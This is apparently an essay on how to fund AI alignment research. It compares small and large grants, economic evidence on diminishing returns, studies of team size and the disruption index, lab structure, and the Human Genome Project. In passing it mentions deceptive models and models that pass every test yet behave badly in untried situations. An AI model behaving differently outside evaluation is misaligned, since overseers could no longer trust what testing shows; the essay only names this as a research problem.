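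Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants from the latest cycle, made between April 2025 and June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less. These small grants paid for things like a trip to a conference, temporary support for a software library or tools for studying whether a model's written reasoning is honest. More than half of the $2 million total went to eight projects. The largest recipient, Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. The other seven included a feature film, a blogging fellowship and the organisation that runs LessWrong. The programme was designed to spread money widely, but much of the money went to a few projects, and a good deal of that funded work outside alignment.

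Over the whole programme, the average project received about $25,000, which would pay one person for one to three months at the rates in Hobbhahn's starter package. Manifund's regranting therefore funds first attempts but does not support many small teams for long, and other funders have to pay for the second year.

Good projects may still be going unfunded. An anonymous regrantor reports in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that they have seen many of the best cheap projects go without funding while large sums go to prestigious ones. One commenter replied that when every other funder has passed on a project, they may have seen a flaw that the next funder has missed. Both can be right, because a large funder that didn't fund a $20,000 proposal may have found faults in it or may never have read it. A regrantor can sometimes find out by asking the applicant which funders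 turned the project down and why.

### A small grant that led to a large team

Supporters of small grants can fairly argue that nobody could have given Timaeus $160 million in 2023, when it was a handful of people with a six-month plan. Coefficient could make its large grant in 2026 partly because other funders had paid for the team's early work in 2023 and 2024. A funder that makes only large grants depends on others to fund that early work.

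Supporters of large teams can point out that the leaders of Timaeus, a small, independent organisation with several million dollars behind it, later gave it up because they thought they would achieve more inside a big one. The other half of Resolution's founding team came from a government institute, so small grants were only one route to it. The merger also left the field with one fewer independent group, which matters if a funder wants separate attempts at the same problem.

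The history of Timaeus fits staged funding better than a permanent choice of small or large teams. In staged funding, funders start many teams cheaply and give much more to the few that do well. MATS followed the same path with a single funder. Resolution's $160 million would fund 266 teams for a first year like Timaeus's in 2023, if a funder could find that many teams worth starting.

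## Whether returns fall as grants grow

Whether 266 small grants would achieve more than one grant of $160 million depends partly on how fast a team's output rises with its funding. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, describe this relationship with a short formula:

impact = a × funding^b

The constant a reflects how productive a researcher is, and b is the funding exponent. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If b is below 1, doubling the grant less than doubles the impact, perhaps because the researcher has no more hours to give. If b is above 1, doubling the grant more than doubles the impact, perhaps because the members of a larger group help one another.

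Suppose a funder gives its whole budget, F, to one researcher, whose impact is a × F^b. If the funder instead divides F equally among n researchers, each has an impact of a × (F/n)^b. Their total impact is n × a × (F/n)^b, which equals n^(1−b) × a × F^b. Splitting the budget therefore multiplies total impact by n^(1−b), however large the budget is.

The table compares giving a whole budget to one researcher with splitting it equally among ten, using three of the exponents Fortin and Currie estimated for Canadian scientists. The last column shows how productive the ten researchers would need to be, as a percentage of the single researcher's productivity, for the two plans to produce equal results.

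| Exponent | Measure of impact | Effect of doubling one grant | Ten small grants compared with one large one | Productivity the ten need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Papers in animal biology | 1.3 times | 4.0 times | 25% |
| 0.84 | Papers in chemistry | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 69% |
| 1.14 | Citations in chemistry | 2.2 times | 0.7 times | 138% |

The last column matters because the formula assumes that the tenth researcher is as productive as the first. With an exponent of 0.40, a funder could support applicants far down its list and still gain by splitting the money. With an exponent of 0.84, it would lose by splitting if the ten were on average only two-thirds as productive as the best candidate.

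A funder that knows how productive each researcher is should give more to the more productive ones, even when returns fall. Total impact is highest when an extra dollar would add the same amount everywhere, which requires each grant to be proportional to a^(1/(1−b)), where a is the researcher's productivity and b is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.40, someone twice as productive as a colleague should get about three times as much money. With 0.84, the same person should get 76 times as much. Falling returns alone therefore don't justify small grants, because a funder who can recognise the best people should still concentrate its money heavily if the exponent is only a little below 1.

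The formula also lets the first dollar produce something. Fixed costs break that assumption and can reverse the result.

### Small grants in Canada

Fortin and Currie studied 374 university researchers who held grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 2002. They compared each researcher's total funding over four years with four measures of impact: number of papers, total citations to those papers, citations to the most-cited paper, and number of papers among roughly the top 5% in the discipline. They did this for three disciplines (animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution), which gave twelve exponents relating impact to funding, from 0.22 to 1.14.

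Eleven of the twelve exponents are below 1, but only seven differ significantly from it. The clearest results are for highly cited papers, with exponents of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.43. None of the three exponents for total citations differs significantly from 1, so a funder could not tell from these data whether splitting grants would increase total citations.

The result also depends on whether the lowest-funded researchers are included. Below about C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, impact seemed not to vary with funding. When Fortin and Currie left those researchers out, the exponent for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98 in animal biology and from 0.84 to 1.12 in chemistry. They write that their case for many small grants still holds, but with an exponent of 0.98, splitting one grant into ten would produce only 5% more papers.

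Funding explained between 3% and 28% of the variation in impact among researchers. Two people with the same grant often did very differently, which is a reason to make more grants if the aim is one outstanding paper. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than that of someone with average funding. But the council could support two people with average funding for the same money, and Fortin and Currie calculated that the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from such a pair. The pair also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited.

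Researchers whose grants grew from the first four-year period to the next did not, on average, increase their impact. What researchers achieved in the first period best predicted what they achieved in the second. This comparison is more convincing than the others because it follows the same people over time, but some of the extra money may have funded work that took more than four years to publish.

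*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) applied the same formula to all 12,720 university researchers in Quebec outside the arts and humanities. It compared their yearly grant income between 1998 and 2012 with their publications between 2000 and 2013. The exponents ran from 0.08 to 0.32, which would make ten equal grants about five to eight times as productive as one grant of the same total value.

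These low exponents are fragile. About a fifth of the researchers had no grants at all. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation needs a stand-in value for their funding, and the choice of value can change the exponent. A few outliers also affect the results heavily. When Mongeon and colleagues removed them, the exponents ranged from 0.27 to 1.22. In natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of 3,142 researchers raised the exponent for highly cited papers from 0.24 to 1.22. At the lower exponent, splitting one grant into ten equal ones would yield almost six times as many highly cited papers, while at the higher exponent it would yield 40% fewer.

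Mongeon and colleagues also drew curves that do not assume a single exponent. In most cases output rose quickly up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that. In natural sciences and engineering, output started to fall at around C$300,000.

The 20 best-funded people in that field had 40 times the average funding and published 5 times as many papers. In health, the top 20 had 27 times the average funding and published 6 times as many papers. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of these people were older researchers with important administrative jobs, including many deans and heads of department. A dean may lend a famous name to an application and leave the research to colleagues. Because they divided each grant equally among its applicants, a dean could be credited with money that paid for someone else's papers.

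### Larger grants in US biomedicine

Most of these Canadian grants are closer in size to the Long-Term Future Fund's than to the Alignment Project's, which average about $600,000. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, make grants closer to that average.

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, compared funding with output for 2,938 of its investigators (NIGMS, 2010). The median investigator had $220,000 a year, excluding university overheads, and published six papers in about three and a half years. The typical number of papers and the standing of the journals that published them both rose with funding, peaking at around $700,000 a year. Jeremy Berg, the institute's director, called the analysis preliminary and pointed out that it ignored money from outside the NIH. Berg (2010) then plotted every investigator separately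 in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants*. The correlation between funding and number of papers was 0.14, so funding accounted for about 2% of the variation.

The institute later repeated the analysis with funding averaged over three years. According to NIGMS's *Biomedical Research Enterprise*, it also included large centre grants this time, and credited a centre's whole budget and all its papers to one contact person. In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Wahls (2018) reports that output tapered off above $300,000 a year. Wahls also cites an estimate that an investigator's first standard NIH grant, worth $200,000 a year, produces about five papers, while a third grant of the same size adds only one.

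Michael Lauer and colleagues at the NIH extended the analysis to 71,936 researchers. In Wahls's account, an extra dollar brought the greatest return in citations when an investigator already had about $400,000 a year, including overheads. At $200,000 or $800,000, an extra dollar brought only 25% to 40% as much. Wahls wants the NIH to give every funded investigator between $200,000 and $800,000.

A single exponent below 1 does not fit this pattern, because it would make the return on an extra dollar highest for the smallest grants. If the peak is real, funders can also make grants too small. Wahls's sweet spot of $400,000 is probably too low. At that size, an extra dollar does more good than any dollar before it, so adding a little more still raises the average return. A funder choosing one grant size for many similar researchers should therefore go somewhat above $400,000, to the point where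 the return on the next dollar has fallen to the average.

In May 2017, the NIH announced a plan to act on this research by limiting each investigator's support to the equivalent of three standard grants (NIH 2017). The limit would have affected about 6% of investigators and freed money for around 1,600 new awards. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, argued that people with more projects, staff and applications to manage have less time for research. The NIH dropped the plan a month later. Wahls, who favours caps, blames lobbying by a few well-funded scientists.

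Collins's explanation is about one person's attention, but a large alignment organisation has several research leaders. Ten staff at Resolution's second pay level would cost about $3.5 million a year, almost nine times Wahls's sweet spot, but their director might supervise no more people than a biologist whose lab is mostly students. The NIH figures are therefore a poor guide to how much money a research director can use well, though they are more useful for judging the risk of giving several projects to someone who already has too many.

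Evidence about whole institutions is closer in scale to Resolution's grant. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH. Those with more money produced fewer papers and citations per dollar. Errors in funding records can create some of this pattern, because an institution whose funding is overstated will look both richer and less productive per dollar. These institutions also contain hundreds of separate labs, while Resolution intends its research areas to work closely together.

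### The review of 19 studies

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews the published literature and finds 19 studies that compare grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants had a negative effect, no visible effect, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better performance, but did not check whether the benefit shrank as grants grew.

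Seventeen out of 19 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 17 are not independent tests. Six use NIH grants, including two analyses by Berg of the same investigators, and another two are the Canadian studies by Fortin and Currie and by Mongeon and colleagues. At least one of the 17 also favours neither side. Danthi and colleagues compared two groups of NIH heart and lung grants, one with a median of $1.87 million and the other, funded by the 2009 economic stimulus, with a median of $1.03 million. Both groups earned about the same citation impact per million dollars. This means returns were roughly constant (an exponent near 1), and under constant returns a funder gains nothing by splitting a grant in two.

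The thresholds also vary widely. In Berg's data, output peaked at around $700,000 a year per investigator, while a study of mental health grants found diminishing returns for basic research only above about $4.5 million per project. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the best size depends on the field and the country. Nobody has estimated the best size for alignment research.

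Some of the largest awards in the review are for "centres of excellence", which give one group large-scale, long-term funding. A Japanese study found that such funding was associated with more publications in four of eight fields. A study of 12 Scandinavian centres found that it helped less recognised groups more than those that were already very successful. Funding the most impressive group may bring the lowest marginal return because that group already has what it needs.

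### Why the exponents may be wrong

Almost all of these studies compare people who happened to have different amounts of money, and several errors could distort the comparison.

If better researchers win larger grants, their talent accounts for some of the extra output seen with larger grants. The true exponent would then be lower than the estimates, which would strengthen the case for small grants.

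Poor funding records have the opposite effect. Fortin and Currie did not know what their researchers received from companies or charities, and Berg counted only NIH money. Such random errors make output look less sensitive to funding than it is. If 30% of the variation in recorded funding (on the logarithmic scale these studies use) were random error, a true exponent of 1, which means constant returns, would appear as 0.7, which would look like diminishing returns.

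Differences in research costs can also lower the estimates. A chemist may need a larger grant than an ecologist because the equipment is expensive, yet publish no more papers. Comparing researchers within a discipline reduces this problem, and Fortin and Currie thought little of it remained in their data. To account for these differences, the NIH based its proposed cap on the type and complexity of grants as well as their size. In alignment, costs differ widely even within one programme. The economists and the optimiser researchers in the Alignment Project might publish equally good papers at very different costs, but funding only the economists would produce no research on optimisers.

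Citations are also a doubtful measure of research quality. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) used peer reviewers' scores for 113,877 British articles instead, and found citations to be a poor substitute for those scores in the arts, the humanities and most social sciences. Reviewers scored funded research higher in every field, even after adjustment for team size. The study had no data on grant size, however, and could not establish whether money improved the work or good researchers won the money. Citations are a doubtful measure of alignment research for another reason, which is that some of its output is software, or advice that a company follows in private. A tool like SAELens may help hundreds of researchers without earning citations in proportion.

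Maximising total impact may also be the wrong goal, because one method that reliably detects a deceptive model might do more for safety than a thousand moderately useful papers. Fortin and Currie's comparison of best papers is more relevant to finding such a method than their totals are, and it favours two grants over one. However, this applies only if an average grant is enough to make the discovery.

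### Evidence closer to an experiment

Ideally, a funder would measure the effect of grant size by randomly assigning grants of different sizes to similar teams. No study described here did this with real grants, but some come closer than a simple correlation.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) compared NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000 who scored just well enough to win funding with those who narrowly missed. The two groups were probably about equally good, so any later difference in output should come from the grant. Winning a standard research grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Postdoctoral fellowships also led to about one extra publication, but this was a 20% increase because junior researchers publish less.

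The gain may be only 7% because many losers found money elsewhere, as Jacob and Lefgren suggest, rather than because returns diminish steeply. The implied exponent would be about 0.17 if winners ended up with 50% more total funding than losers, but 1 if they ended up with only 7% more. Without knowing the losers' total funding, we cannot choose between these explanations. The study is good evidence that one more grant from one funder often changes little in a field with many other funders. Alignment had few funders for most of its history, so a rejected applicant was more likely to give up the project, but the NIH result will become more relevant as new donors arrive.

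A South African study in the review by Aagaard and colleagues compared researchers who held generously funded research chairs with matched researchers of similar standing who did not. The chair-holders published somewhat more, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much as a paper from their matched colleagues, and each additional citation 32 times as much. Matching is weaker than a near-miss comparison because the two groups may differ in unrecorded ways. The result still agrees with the correlations, since very generous support for people who were already productive led to little extra output.

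These studies, like the within-person comparison by Fortin and Currie, suggest that poor data alone does not explain the appearance of diminishing returns. None of them gives an exponent that an alignment funder could use or examines an award that creates a new organisation.

### Who gets the money

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated how much science loses because the wrong people have the money. They used a survey that asked 4,003 American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding, rather than counting papers. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of funding. Professors who expect to do more with the money should offer more, so their answers, combined with a model of how professors divide their time, can be used to infer how productive each expects to be.

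In the model, output depends on funding and research time. For about 80% of the professors, the exponent on funding was between 0.2 and 0.6, so doubling their funding without giving them more research time would raise their output by 15% to 52%. Fortin and Currie let research time vary with the grant, so their measure is different, but both results suggest strongly diminishing returns.

Even so, the best allocation in the model would leave funding about as unequal as it is now. It would raise total output by about 160%, mostly by changing who gets the large grants. Among professors in similar fields, after adjusting for other differences, one at the 90th percentile of productivity expected to be about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th. With gaps that wide, unequal grants make sense even though each person's returns fall as their grant grows.

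Bertolotti and colleagues describe their figures as plausible upper bounds. The estimates depend on what professors believe about themselves, so overconfident professors would look like better investments than they are. The questions were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the people invited completed the survey, although those who did resembled the rest in their publications and grants. A funder would also find the ideal allocation hard to carry out, because it would have to identify talent that does not show up on a CV. Rank, age, gender and similar characteristics did little to explain who had too much or too little money.

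To get the same 160% increase in output without moving money between people, universities would need about 40% more research funding in total. Output could grow by more than funding even though returns are falling, partly because the extra money in this calculation is guaranteed. Guaranteed funding would roughly triple, so professors would spend less time looking for grants and more on research. They currently spend about 4.5 hours a week raising money and 18.5 on research.

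### Longer and freer grants

A funder can also reduce fundraising by making grants last longer. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how hypothetical grants would change their work. They chose each grant's size and length at random, up to $2 million and ten years. Longer grants made professors less inclined to hurry, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their existing projects, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would try something unrelated to their current work.

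Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% moved a researcher's chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Most alignment researchers at nonprofits have nothing like tenure, so a three-year grant may not make them bolder if they expect to need a new job when it ends.

The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, and they valued a 1% larger grant almost four times as much as a 1% longer one. These preferences suggest that a typical researcher would accept 12% less money only if the grant lasted about two-thirds longer.

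A real grant scheme has offered researchers a trade close to that 12%. In 2015 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) introduced grants that support a researcher's whole programme instead of a specified project. Researchers got more stability and more freedom to change direction, but the grant had to be their only funding from the institute. NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* reports that the first awards to established investigators were on average 12% below their recent funding. By April 2016 the institute had authorised 123 awards from 179 applications. Many scientists evidently thought the trade worthwhile, though those who cared most about money probably did not apply.

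The best-known study of freer grants concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds leading biomedical scientists. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared its investigators with similar scientists funded by the NIH. According to Myers and Tham, the Hughes investigators produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. A funder that wanted scientists to attempt harder problems would hope for these results, since some of those attempts will fail.

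Hughes grants were larger, longer and less restricted than NIH grants, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. The same difficulty will arise if Resolution does well. Its grant is very large, but it is also unusually free, because Coefficient did not tie the money to research results. If Resolution produces bold research, part of the reason may be this freedom, which a funder could give to a team of five with just as much benefit.

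Short grants can also do damage when they run out. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded labs whose renewals arrived late. Over the two years around the delay, the labs cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts were in payments to staff, and labs with other grants cut less. Joseph Bloom's $25,000 grant lasted six months, and a team funded by grants of that length risks a gap twice a year. Two funders could reduce that risk by giving a small team overlapping grants that end at different times.

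## What large and small research teams each produce

Ten small grants may yield more papers than one large grant, and the papers may also be of different kinds. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), the best-known study of this difference, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It concludes that small teams tend to open new directions, while large teams tend to extend existing ones. Critics argue that this result comes largely from how the study measures disruption, and in October 2026 the two sides were still publishing opposite conclusions from analyses of millions of papers.

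The word "team" can mean a paper's authors, a lab's members or an organisation's staff. Wu and colleagues counted authors. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) found that British biology labs had 7.3 members on average, while the average paper from those labs had 9.3 authors, because labs often work together. Conversely, if Resolution grows to sixty staff but its papers have three authors each, Wu and colleagues' method would count them as the work of small teams. Their study therefore doesn't directly show whether a funder should support large organisations.

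### How the disruption index works

Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The idea is that when a paper changes the direction of a field, later researchers cite it without citing the older work it drew on. When a paper extends earlier work, they tend to cite both. The formula is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. D runs from −1, for a paper that is always cited alongside its references, to 1, for a paper that has completely replaced them in later citations.

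Suppose a paper on detecting lies by AI models cites one earlier paper. Six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the earlier one. The new paper's disruption score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4, which makes it moderately disruptive.

### How large the difference is

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one to fifty members. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten wrote highly cited papers more often, but very few of their papers were among the most disruptive.

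This pattern could arise because large and small teams have different people and study different subjects. Particle physics, for example, needs larger teams than theoretical work. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. When they also controlled for topic, using the words in titles and abstracts, more than 60% remained. They accept that this may miss finer differences between projects. A scientist might recruit ten colleagues because the next project is a big extension of known work, in which case the project determines the size of the team.

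The effect is also much smaller in the index than in the percentages above, which come from ranking papers by their scores. Among papers by the same scientist, each extra author lowered D by 0.00018, or 0.0018 for ten extra authors, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

The trend held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included computer science and engineering. Researchers in those fields publish much of their work at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Much alignment research is machine learning, so the evidence is weakest for the discipline closest to alignment. The software data don't compensate for this very well, because 69% of the projects tied at the maximum score of 1.

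James Evans, one of the study's three authors, advised funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely unconnected projects, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. But the 2017 version of the study found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write what they expect reviewers to like, or that a team may feel bound to a plan once it is funded. If they are right, a funder could support hundreds of small teams and get very little of the originality it wanted, unless it also changed how it chose and supervised them.

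### Long reference lists

A paper's score depends partly on how many references it lists. Suppose the lie-detection paper had also cited a popular survey of its field. Three of the six papers counted as citing only the new paper also cite the survey, and so do thirty papers unrelated to lie detection. The research and its influence are the same, but the score falls from 0.4 to (3 − 5) / (3 + 5 + 32) = −0.05.

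Larger teams cite more references, which could make their papers look less disruptive than they are. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested this on 47 million papers by randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

This test may overcorrect. If a large team drew on forty papers and the deletion leaves ten, a later paper that cites the team's work and one of the missing thirty will count as citing only the team's work. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper appears to have. They do not claim that adding authors causes more disruption.

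In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) used regression, which doesn't require deleting any data, to control for the numbers of references and citations in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. Disruption rose slightly with team size, but the difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as noise.

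Petersen and colleagues counted only citations from the first five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that papers by small teams take longer to find readers. When they ran the same regression with ten or more years of citations, large teams again looked less disruptive. They found the same reversal when they scored one set of 2005 papers after five years and again after twenty. However, Huang and Xie's result, with equal reference lists, held for every citation period from two to thirty years, so the choice of period does not fully explain the disagreement.

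If small teams' best ideas do take a decade to be recognised, that is a serious drawback for a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years. Alignment researchers might notice a good idea faster than most scientists, because they share work online before journals publish it, but nobody has measured how long recognition takes in alignment.

### A rival index

Huang and Xie also proposed an index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. In the original lie-detection example, the paper scores 0.4 against its well-known reference and 1 against the obscure one, for an average of 0.7. Adding the popular survey lowers the average to 0.48, a much smaller fall than on the standard index. On Huang and Xie's index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

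The new index ranked a randomly chosen celebrated paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 94% of the time in each of six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. The standard index did so between 26% and 79% of the time.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argue that the new index is good at recognising important papers but bad at distinguishing disruption from development. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms. The paper extended another group's very recent discovery of the state in rubidium, and it later contributed to a Nobel Prize. The standard index gives it −0.55 and the new one +0.61. The standard index classes 107 Nobel-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new index classes 106 of them as disruptive.

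The lie-detection example shows why this happens. The obscure reference, which influenced no one else, raised the new index from 0.4 to 0.7. Lin and colleagues prove that a reference can pull the score below zero only if it has more than half as many citations as the new paper. A heavily cited paper will therefore look disruptive beside most of its references. Large teams' papers receive more citations on average, which alone might produce the pattern Huang and Xie found.

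Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the 5% that most strongly develop existing work, especially when they had ten or more authors. This is good evidence that large teams more often extend existing work. The comparison does not test whether small teams write more of the most disruptive papers, the question that matters most to a funder looking for new directions.

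### Missing references and odd results

A paper with no recorded references gets a disruption score of 1 as soon as somebody cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. They were criticising a 2023 claim by Park, Leahey and Funk that science has become less disruptive since 1945. But the same errors could also make small teams look more disruptive than they are, because older papers have fewer authors and more missing data.

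In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' own data were worse. About a fifth of the sample they could check was not research, and the full dataset included children's books by Dr. Seuss. They still found a decline after excluding everything without references. *Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, as reported by VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works.

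Missing references probably do not explain the whole difference between small and large teams. When Huang and Xie left out papers with fewer than five references, small teams still scored higher on the standard index.

A more basic doubt is whether the index measures originality. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) points out that in one recent dataset Iraq and Nigeria have the largest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%, against 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suspect the index reflects local citing habits. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with researchers' opinions of their own papers and found that the papers they considered groundbreaking did not stand out on the index. Researchers are not neutral judges of their own work, but earlier comparisons with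 the opinions of outside experts also gave mixed results, according to the review *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023).

The most secure finding in the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues, which does not depend on the index, is that small teams cite older and less popular work than large teams, which draw on recent successes. This is a reason to expect small alignment teams to pursue ideas that others have neglected. It is still unknown whether those ideas lead to breakthroughs more often, and large teams also have a good record. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade.

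### Research leaders and junior staff

Lab size is a closer measure of what a funder pays for. Cook and colleagues asked 2,849 principal investigators in British biology departments how many people worked for them, and got 398 usable replies. They then counted each lab's papers over five years. Output rose with lab size to the power of 0.57, so a lab twice the size produced about 48% more papers.

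Output per person fell with lab size because the principal investigator's large contribution was spread over more people. A lab produced roughly 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each member other than the principal investigator. A straight line fitted the results about as well as a curve, so the members of larger labs seemed to add as much as those of smaller ones. The data therefore do not support bad management as the explanation for larger labs' lower output per person.

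By this formula, one principal investigator with 13 staff would produce about 35 papers. The same 14 people split into two labs, each with a principal investigator and six staff, would produce 43. A principal investigator contributes about as much as five other members, so hiring another principal investigator is the better use of money unless they cost more than five times as much as a typical staff member. Cook and colleagues thought such a high cost unlikely in Britain. They also found that a postdoc added 3.5 papers in five years and a PhD student 1.5.

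However, the 10.1 papers include many that principal investigators wrote with other labs, thanks to contacts and reputations that took years to build. A newly promoted leader would not publish that much at first, and Cook and colleagues warn that recruiting more leaders would probably lower their average quality. Lab size was almost unrelated to how often the papers were cited.

The useful lesson for alignment concerns the number of research leaders, and an organisation of any size can have many. If Resolution employs sixty people under five directors, each area will have about twelve people, well within the range of lab sizes in the British study. If it adds thirty junior researchers without adding anyone able to lead them, it should expect each new hire to contribute less.

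Evidence on whole organisations favours size more, though less consistently. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 studies, 42 of which reached one overall conclusion or none. Larger size brought increasing returns in only 3 of the 12 studies of research teams, but in 9 of the 13 studies of universities and institutes. A big university can share equipment and specialists between labs that remain small. It can also attract better researchers, which would produce the same pattern. Some studies of institutions compare only totals. Ma, Mondragón and Latora (2015), in *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research*, found that the British universities at the centre of engineering collaborations had more money and more citations, but this does not show how much they achieved per pound.

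### Flat teams and shared offices

Two teams of the same size can be organised differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans used almost 90,000 reports of who did what on a paper to estimate the share of authors who led the work, then extended the estimate to 16 million papers. Hierarchical teams, in which a few people led and the rest supported them, produced less novel work than flat ones. Their papers were cited more at first but had less influence in the long run. The difference remained when the same person worked in flat and hierarchical teams of equal size.

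This is encouraging for Resolution's plan to give its research directors substantial control, but the study is about who leads each project. An organisation could have five independent directors and still be hierarchical if everyone below them carries out the directors' ideas. Some of the difference may also come from the type of research, since a proof may need three people thinking about the same problem, while a large experiment may need one person to design it and nine to run it. The finding on disruption also has the same problems as the index it uses.

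In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications and found that teams spread across cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of the distant teams tended to share technical tasks late in a project and were less likely to think up the research together. Petersen and colleagues criticise the study for not controlling for the number of references and for controlling only crudely for team size and date. The crude controls are a real weakness because distant teams are often large and recent.

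*Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022) avoids these problems by randomly assigning pairs of people to work together in person or by video. Pairs on video had fewer creative ideas, both in the laboratory and among engineers at a company with offices in five countries, but they were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. An hour of brainstorming is very different from three years of research, but the result supports the belief of Resolution's founders that people should work in the same building, at least when they are looking for ideas, though it gives no reason for them to have the same employer.

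### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, shows what a large coordinated effort can do. It set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, and cost about $3 billion. Twenty centres in six countries contributed to the draft published in 2001. Petersen and colleagues quote a disruption score of −0.017 for the 2001 paper, in the bottom 6%, against 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. They consider the comparison unfair, because the genome paper had 452 references and the older one had six. But even if the score is right, a funder that supported only disruptive work would have turned down a very useful project, whose results researchers all over the world still build on.

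The Human Genome Project could use so many people because its goal was precise and its work could be divided. The finished sequence was to have no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Anyone could check a stretch of DNA by reading it again, and managers could calculate what each centre charged per letter. Each centre could read part of a chromosome without waiting for a theory from another, and the pieces overlapped, so they could be joined afterwards. Funders could also compare centres before committing themselves. The NIH paid for pilot projects at several American centres in 1996 and gave large awards to three of them in 1999.

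Some alignment work meets both conditions. Fifty people can run the same safety tests on fifty models, or repeat published experiments to see which results hold up. But the field's main aim has no agreed standard comparable to one error in 10,000. A model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried, and researchers disagree about what evidence would rule this out. RESI, the theory nonprofit, is in effect trying to meet the first condition by defining safety precisely. If it succeeds, a large project to build systems that meet its definition would make much more sense than it does today.

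The second condition causes a different problem for supporters of a single large organisation. The genome project could use twenty centres because its parts fitted together without much discussion. Resolution's founders argue that the parts of alignment do not. The project is therefore a good precedent for spending a lot of money on one goal, but a poor one for putting everybody under one employer.

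## Whether funders can pick the best teams, and the case for lotteries

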